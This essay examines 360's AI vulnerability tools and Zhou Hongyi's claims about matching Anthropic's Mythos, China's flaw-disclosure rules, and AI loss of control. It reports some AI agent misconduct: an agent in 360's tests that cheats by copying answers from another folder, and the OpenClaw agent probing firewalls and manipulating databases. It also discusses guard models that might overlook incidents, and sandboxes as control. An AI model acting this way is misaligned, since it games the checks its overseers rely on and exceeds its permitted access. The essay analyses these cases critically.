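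This answers the objection about patches, but a supply of flaws alone doesn't threaten a particular power grid. The attacker needs flaws in the equipment that grid uses, and may have to spend months inside its network learning how everything works.

Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish. Martin Libicki listed this as the first difficulty in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), also written for RAND. Radar can trace a missile to its launch site, but a hacker can attack through computers in a third country and use somebody else's tools. If 360 really can trace nearly every attack, this is less of a problem for China than Libicki feared. But Zhou also said that AI would soon let ordinary people launch attacks that once only states could, and threatening Washington would not deter a criminal gang.

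Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University had already criticised this sort of comparison between AI and nuclear technology in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025) for ignoring how differently the two work. They also thought that a Cold War picture of China and the United States left out everyone else.

Zhou has a better argument that doesn't depend on the comparison with the bomb. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye included denial among the ways to deter an attack. The defender makes success so unlikely or expensive that the attacker doesn't bother. Finding and fixing one's own flaws does this. It requires neither secret weapons nor certainty about who the attacker is, and it is worth doing even if it deters nobody. Zhou mostly argued this way in April, when he told Ma Jun that China should use AI to patch its own systems and to answer attacking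 agents with defending ones.

### The monopoly after June

Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos 5 in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), dated 21 August. It added the model to its Claude Security product, promised to make it available for partners' defence tools and announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

Anthropic also planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program. Glasswing had begun in April with a small group of organisations, and the company now wanted to help more teams use its most advanced models for defence.

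None of this helps 360, because Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) also bars companies elsewhere that are more than half Chinese-owned. Zhou was right that China would be left out, and wider access for everyone else makes the exclusion more one-sided.

The monopoly looks less secure now that Chinese models can program as well. In the keynote, Zhou attributed Mythos's hacking ability to its training on code. He told TMTPost in October that Chinese models had reached the threshold of the world's top tier and become usable for programming and agents. Jie Tang, the Tsinghua University professor who founded the Chinese AI company Z.ai, expected a Chinese model in the class of Mythos before the first quarter of 2027, according to The Decoder.

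Tang's date is only a forecast, and a model that programs well may still be unable to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. But if he is right, the American monopoly will have lasted less than a year. Moonshot and other Chinese companies also publish open models, which no government can easily withdraw once they are released.

Zhou's nuclear comparison is hard to reconcile with his long-standing support for open models. In October he said open source was certain to win and complained that Americans talked about it as if it were nuclear proliferation. But if an AI that finds and exploits vulnerabilities is a nuclear weapon, as he said in June, then releasing one for anyone to download is proliferation.

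### Loss of control

In the keynote, Zhou described the danger as a hostile state with better AI. By 2 September, when he spoke at a forum in Tianjin, he had added AI that breaks through its own limits as a third threat, alongside automated bug-hunting and automated attacks, according to company publicity that Caijing carried. He told TMTPost co-founder Liu Xiangming, in an interview the outlet published on 14 October, that loss of control over AI was certain. Three years earlier, he had treated a threat to humanity from AI as a long-term risk.

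Zhou gave four reasons for thinking that AI can now do serious damage. Agents can operate production lines as well as write text. AI finds vulnerabilities that people can't. Developers can put a hacker's experience into an agent and copy it, which gives them a thousand fairly good hackers that never sleep instead of one brilliant human. And AI companies are working on systems that improve themselves, which he compared to a virus that evolves each time people find a drug. He admitted that nobody had a mature method for this yet.

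Some of the damage would come from criminals and some from random errors, but Zhou was most worried about training. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for reaching a goal. Zhou said that this gives every large model a tendency to reach its goal by any means, and that a strong enough goal overrides any moral training. He said that in 360's own tests, an agent that found the answers in another folder would cheat before trying to do the work.

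This is why he thought AI could turn against people without being conscious, and he is right. A chess program can beat someone without wanting or feeling anything, and an agent can treat a person as an obstacle in the same way.

The words "every" and "certain" are harder to defend. An agent that copies answers has found a shortcut, but that doesn't show that moral training always fails. Zhou also cited recent incidents at American AI companies, in which models attacking practice targets for a score came up with methods that people hadn't imagined. Those incidents are closer to his claim, but a few cases can't show that every model will behave this way.

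Zhou's certainty also depends heavily on how he defines loss of control. He includes criminal misuse and hallucination, both of which have already happened. He said the size of the harm is what matters, and compared an escaped mouse with an escaped tiger. He doubted that today's AI would cause a disaster. A 2025 Tsinghua University glossary of AI risk terms found no established Chinese definition of loss of control, and distinguished between a machine not behaving as people intend and people no longer being able to manage it. The cheating agent is an example only of the first, since 360's staff could presumably switch it off.

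The interview is hard to reconcile with the keynote. In June, Zhou wanted China to match Mythos quickly, and compared Mythos to a weapon that has no goals of its own. By his October reasoning, an agent that developers reward for breaking into computers is about the worst thing to lose control of, and it could harm its owner first.

He had also become more suspicious of American alarm, which he had taken in June as proof of how powerful Mythos was. He now thought companies were exaggerating their models' misbehaviour, partly for publicity and partly to get regulations that would hold back competitors. He said they were calling for the brakes with a foot on the accelerator. But he insisted the underlying danger was real.

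His remedy was still to govern models with models. He said companies should assign other agents to guard their working agents, and should be able to observe an agent, stop it or close its sandbox (the isolated environment it runs in) at any time. He contrasted this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that he said had probed firewalls and tried to manipulate databases when allowed to run freely on an internal network. He was also promoting Nano Work, 360's office agent, which he said the company had designed differently.

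The sandbox is the more dependable part, because it works whatever the agent is trying to do, as long as the agent can't break out. The guards are models too, so if every model will cheat to reach its goal, a guard whose goal is to report few incidents may learn to overlook them.

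## The tools announced in 2026 and the evidence for them

Zhou announced two new 360 tools: Tulongfeng, which looks for vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen, which defends networks. Their joint name, "Yitian Tulong", comes from a Chinese martial arts novel about a heavenly sword and a dragon sabre. Zhou said Tulongfeng had "Mythos-equivalent capabilities", AsiaOne reported. He also thought it was better than Mythos in some respects, according to CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026).

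In the same speech he said that Chinese models were still 20 to 30% behind American ones in basic ability, and that China must not wait for them to catch up. So 360 claims to have matched Mythos with a weaker model.

### A team of agents

Zhou likened the American approach to raising a genius hacker and 360's to organising a professional team. 360's agents work inside a harness, the software around a model that selects what it reads, gives it tools and divides up the work. Li Xinma (2026) reports in *让Agent挖漏洞* that Zhou said a good harness can make an 80-point model perform at 90. 360 also gives its agents material from twenty years of security work, including 250,000 vulnerabilities it has reported to regulators and 38 billion attack samples.

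Li and CBINEWS describe Tulongfeng's work in roughly these stages:

1. The agents work out how someone might attack a program and pick its riskiest parts.
2. They follow data from file to file through the code, looking for places where it could cause harm.
3. The system builds a sandbox, writes attack code and tests each suspected flaw there.
4. The agents review how the job went, so that they do better next time.

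The third stage is the most valuable. Zhou accepted that Tulongfeng would report fewer flaws than a system that searched everything, but said that each one would be confirmed. The American internet company Cloudflare, which tested Mythos Preview, has said that people have to spend time dismissing every speculative finding, but can act at once on one that comes with a working demonstration.

Zhou was wrong, however, that only 360 had made this approach work. Six weeks earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced a system of more than 100 specialised agents that Microsoft used to find flaws before its monthly security update (Nadella, 2026, *Microsoft's multi-agent security system found 16 Patch Tuesday bugs*). Cloudflare also has a multi-agent system, in which one agent per type of attack tries to break the code and others then try to disprove its findings.

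These examples support the idea that teams of agents are good at finding vulnerabilities. But they also show that American companies can put their stronger models in a harness too, so the harness won't necessarily close the gap. Even by Zhou's own rough numbers, if the American model scores 100, a Chinese model 20% behind it scores 80, and raising that to 90 closes only half the gap.

There is some evidence that the model matters less than Anthropic's publicity suggests. TechRadar describes a paper, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, in which publicly available models such as GPT-5.5 found some of the same vulnerabilities as Mythos under controlled conditions. But rediscovering a flaw is easier when the experimenters already know where to point the model. 360's own research report, published the day before the keynote, made more modest claims than Zhou did. Its researchers thought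 neither approach was entirely right, and credited strong general models with broader coverage.

The size of the gap depends on the test, and Zhou didn't name one. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, found in one test that GLM-5.2, an open model from China's Z.ai, was better at finding vulnerabilities than the latest Claude models then available, according to *Qihoo 360* (Antipov, 2026). But Mythos, the model Zhou wanted to match, was not on general release, so the result is weak evidence of how far Chinese models were behind it.

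360 designed Yitianzhen to handle attacks in progress by judging alerts, planning a response and carrying it out on a live network with hardly anyone on duty. According to TMTPost, Zhou told reporters that many intruders get in with weak passwords or by tricking employees, so a company would need a defence even if Tulongfeng found every flaw in its software. He also thought human defenders had become too expensive, and compared them to air-defence missiles costing up to a million dollars each, fired at drones that cost a few thousand.

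360's press release presented both tools as launched. But Li wrote two weeks later that Yitianzhen was still to come, and Wang Xiaojuan's *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos* also described it as planned. 360 gave counts for Tulongfeng but no comparable results for Yitianzhen, so there is little to assess yet.

### Who has confirmed the vulnerabilities

360 said in June that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities. Outsiders had confirmed far fewer.

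| Where 360 found them | 360's count | Confirmation from outside |
|---|---|---|
| All software | 3,432 | Chinese authorities confirmed 105 |
| Flowise, a tool for building AI applications | 13 | The project confirmed 12 and had fixed 5 |
| OpenClaw and ten products based on it | 23 | OpenClaw's creator acknowledged flaws, according to Li |
| Windows, Office and Excel | 3 highlighted by Zhou | Microsoft acknowledged them, according to Zhou |

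The 105 are about 3% of the total. The authorities may not have looked at the rest, so the share of real vulnerabilities could be anywhere from 3% to nearly 100%. Flowise's developers accepted 12 of 13, which suggests that the share may be high, but 360 chose which results to publicise.

It's also unclear how serious most of the 105 flaws are. CBINEWS reported that all of them were high-risk, but 360 said in its press release only that China's national vulnerability database had rated several that way. 360 itself rated 12 of the 23 flaws in OpenClaw and its derivatives as high-risk or worse.

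The Microsoft flaws are the most impressive because so many people had already examined the software. Zhou said the Windows flaw had gone unnoticed for five years, the Office flaw for eight and the Excel flaw for ten. The Windows flaw let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it, and the Office flaw let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

360 claimed to have found a Windows flaw listed as CVE-2026-24293, but Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. Two teams can find the same flaw independently, so 360's claim may be honest. But if this is the five-year-old flaw from the keynote, it is weaker evidence than Zhou made it sound.

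The People's Posts and Telecommunications News reported in *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) that 360's count of vulnerabilities had passed 15,000 by late October. That is about 90 new vulnerabilities a day since the keynote. Xu Xiaofeng (2026) adds in *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例* that they include flaws in two American coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Neither article updates the figure of 105.

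Even a diligent authority would fall behind at 90 vulnerabilities a day. Anthropic has the same problem with Mythos. According to TechRadar, it says that checking, reporting and patching flaws now take longer than finding them. 360 could still make its total easier to trust by listing the vulnerabilities that software makers have already fixed, since that would give attackers little help.

### The first outside analysis

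Before announcing Tulongfeng in June, 360 had already said that its AI had found nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than 50 of them of high severity. It also credited the system with a role in finding about half of the flaws that 360 found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest that the company won. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies, analysed these claims in April for Natto Thoughts, a research group that studies Chinese cybersecurity.

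Benincasa took the system seriously but didn't think it matched the reasoning that Anthropic described in Mythos. He thought a better comparison was Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of a researcher's work instead of doing the whole job alone. He told Bloomberg that even if 360 had exaggerated, AI was turning from an assistant into something closer to an engine for finding vulnerabilities at scale. Insurance Journal carried the Bloomberg article as *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos*.

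He made that judgement two months before the keynote, and 360's count more than tripled in that time. But his objection was about how much the system can do without people, which the count doesn't measure.

### What happens to a flaw after 360 finds it

Benincasa was more concerned about Chinese law than about 360's technology. Under rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. Benincasa argues that the reporting system passes the work of China's best researchers to its intelligence agencies before the public hears of it.

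This matters abroad because other countries use much of the same software. If 360 finds a flaw in Windows, it can tell Microsoft, but Chinese agencies may also learn of the flaw before Microsoft's customers have a patch. The agencies could use it to break into foreign networks in the meantime.

360 also contributes directly to a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. Antipov reports that earlier research by Dakota Cary, a China specialist at Georgetown University, found that 360 had supplied at least 35 vulnerabilities a year. Cary worries that the ministry delays publishing some flaws, which leaves time to use them in secret operations. With its own AI, 360 could find more flaws and hand them over faster.

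That shows Chinese spies have an opportunity to use flaws found by Tulongfeng, but not that they have done so. American agencies have also kept flaws secret, including the one WannaCry exploited, but American companies have no general duty to report their discoveries to the government. The 105 confirmations are the best official evidence that Tulongfeng works. For people outside China, they are also a reason for concern, because the Chinese state knows about all 105 flaws.

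### Tests since the keynote

360 got two outside results in October. The first came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, which assessed whether an agent could carry out the whole job, from obtaining the code to writing the final report. Tulongfeng met all 12 requirements, which covered target variety, task difficulty, degree of automation and accuracy of findings. It was the first product in China to pass.

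The institute's evaluation is better evidence than 360's own count because someone other than 360 set the requirements. The institute found that people could verify and reproduce Tulongfeng's findings. But passing only means meeting a minimum standard, and the published summary includes no false-alarm rate or comparison with Mythos.

The second result is easier to compare because it comes from CyberGym, an international benchmark whose leaderboard also includes systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CyberGym uses 1,507 vulnerabilities that people had already found in open-source software. Normally the AI receives the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. Tulongfeng took first place with success rates of 99.27%, 99.47% and 99.40% in three runs, failing on 8 to 11 tasks each time, according to company publicity published by Caijing,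 *刷新世界纪录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym* (2026).

This excellent score makes it hard to dismiss Tulongfeng as mere marketing. But the headline calls it a rate of *finding* vulnerabilities, while the article correctly says *reproducing*. A tool that can reproduce a flaw it has been told about may not be able to find that flaw on its own. The flaws are also old and public, and 360 builds its agents on a large collection of known vulnerabilities. If that collection includes the flaws in the test, Tulongfeng may have recognised some of them.

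Another limitation of CyberGym is that the leading system solves 99.4% of its tasks, so the scores can't show which of two very good systems would do better on harder tasks.

### What a fair comparison would need

The vulnerability totals for Tulongfeng and Mythos aren't comparable. Antipov compared 360's 3,432 vulnerabilities with the more than 6,000 that Anthropic had reported, but all of Anthropic's were of high or critical severity, compared with only a little over 5% of 360's in April. Anthropic's numbers also have a weakness, as SecurityWeek noted that public records credited the company with only a few dozen vulnerabilities that spring. Mythos did have support from named users, including Mozilla, which said Mythos had helped find more than 270 flaws in Firefox.

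In a fair test, both systems would search the same code, including programs whose flaws were unknown when the developers built the systems. They would have the same computing budget and amount of human help. Independent experts would judge the findings without knowing which system had produced them, and count the false alarms as well as the real flaws. The experts would also check whether each system could combine several flaws into a working attack, because Cloudflare found that Mythos was particularly good at this.

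A neutral test would be difficult to arrange because the tester would need permission from both Anthropic and 360. Washington has lifted its export order, according to Antipov, but Anthropic still doesn't sell to Chinese companies, and 360 limits who can use Tulongfeng.

360 didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment in April and didn't comment to Forbes in June. According to Li, Zhou called the two systems equal because Tulongfeng could find the three main types of vulnerability. That range doesn't establish that Tulongfeng is as good at finding them as the other system.

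The claim that 360's system is "Mythos-equivalent" remains unproven. The October results suggest that the system is strong, perhaps stronger than the one Benincasa saw in April, but they don't measure whether it can match Mythos at finding serious, previously unknown flaws.

### The Shield of Bedrock

At the conference, Zhou also launched the "Shield of Bedrock" (*Panshi zhi Dun*), a Chinese counterpart to Project Glasswing. It gives important Chinese technology suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure the first access to both tools. 360 named ten initial members:

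- **Chips:** Phytium, Hygon and Biren.
- **Operating systems:** Kylin and UnionTech.
- **Other software:** Dameng (databases), Kingdee (business software) and Baolande (middleware, which connects applications to the systems beneath them).
- **Cloud and security:** China Mobile's cloud business and Hillstone Networks.

Zhou spoke of 20 suppliers in all and promised to search critical infrastructure for flaws free of charge.

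The members are a sensible choice because they make the sort of Chinese products that Glasswing is likely to leave out. A fix in Kylin's operating system would also protect Kylin's customers, including those outside the Shield.

Zhou said that only authorised business customers should have access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, because unrestricted release would let ordinary people launch cyberattacks. Anthropic restricted Mythos for a similar reason.

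Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026), analysts at the research firm Gartner, warned in *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品* that companies in China could fall into a "double exclusion" trap because 360 had opened its tool only to an elite group of domestic partners. A foreign manufacturer's Chinese subsidiary, for example, might get no help from Glasswing or the Shield. The analysts advised companies to monitor their weak points continuously, patch faster and plan to isolate their Chinese computer systems.

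360 has since widened access. By late October, more than 500 companies, including firms in finance, energy and manufacturing, had connected to Tulongfeng for security tests. That weakens the complaint about a small elite, but 360 hasn't said how many of the 500 are foreign-owned companies, which had the fewest alternatives.

### The retreat from Security Lobster

While promoting these new agents, Zhou gave up on OpenClaw, a desktop agent that Chinese users call "the lobster". It had been popular in China for about half a year. 360 had released a version called Security Lobster, hoping to stop the agent from deleting files or damaging the machine.

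At the conference, Zhou said the problem couldn't be solved inside a company's network. He explained in the Beijing News's *周鸿祎不再做"安全龙虾"了，要做中国版Mythos* (2026) that the agent changes as it learns and nobody can predict what it will do. He told TMTPost that 360 had spent six months on it. He likened such an agent to an employee who ignores the rules and has unlimited permissions.

His other reason was cost, since an agent that explores freely can use tens or even a hundred times as many tokens as one that follows a set workflow. Zhou said the lobster could use more than ten million tokens just to check the weather, and about a hundred million to make a set of slides. 360 therefore gave its office agent, Nano Work, a more controlled design, with approved tools and an isolated virtual machine or cloud workspace.

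Security Lobster also had a much more ordinary flaw. In March, people online reported that its installer contained a private key, the secret a server uses to prove its identity. DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) confirmed that the key was genuine and matched a certificate issued on 12 March, which covered every address under the product's domain.

Anyone who had the key and could redirect a user's internet traffic could have posed as 360's server. They might then have read the user's conversations with the agent, changed its answers or sent a malicious update. 360 replaced the certificate on 16 March. DomainTools didn't establish whether anyone had misused the key. Even so, a security company shouldn't put such a key in an installer, and 360 could have avoided the mistake without any advance in AI.

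In explaining why he abandoned Security Lobster, Zhou said that companies can't accept software that keeps changing after they buy it, yet 360 advertises that its new tool Tulongfeng gets cleverer with use. That may be acceptable for Tulongfeng, which can test its attacks in a sandbox, away from a customer's working systems. Zhou's objection is harder to answer for Yitianzhen, another new tool, because 360 wants it to plan its own tasks and act on a live network with almost no human supervision.
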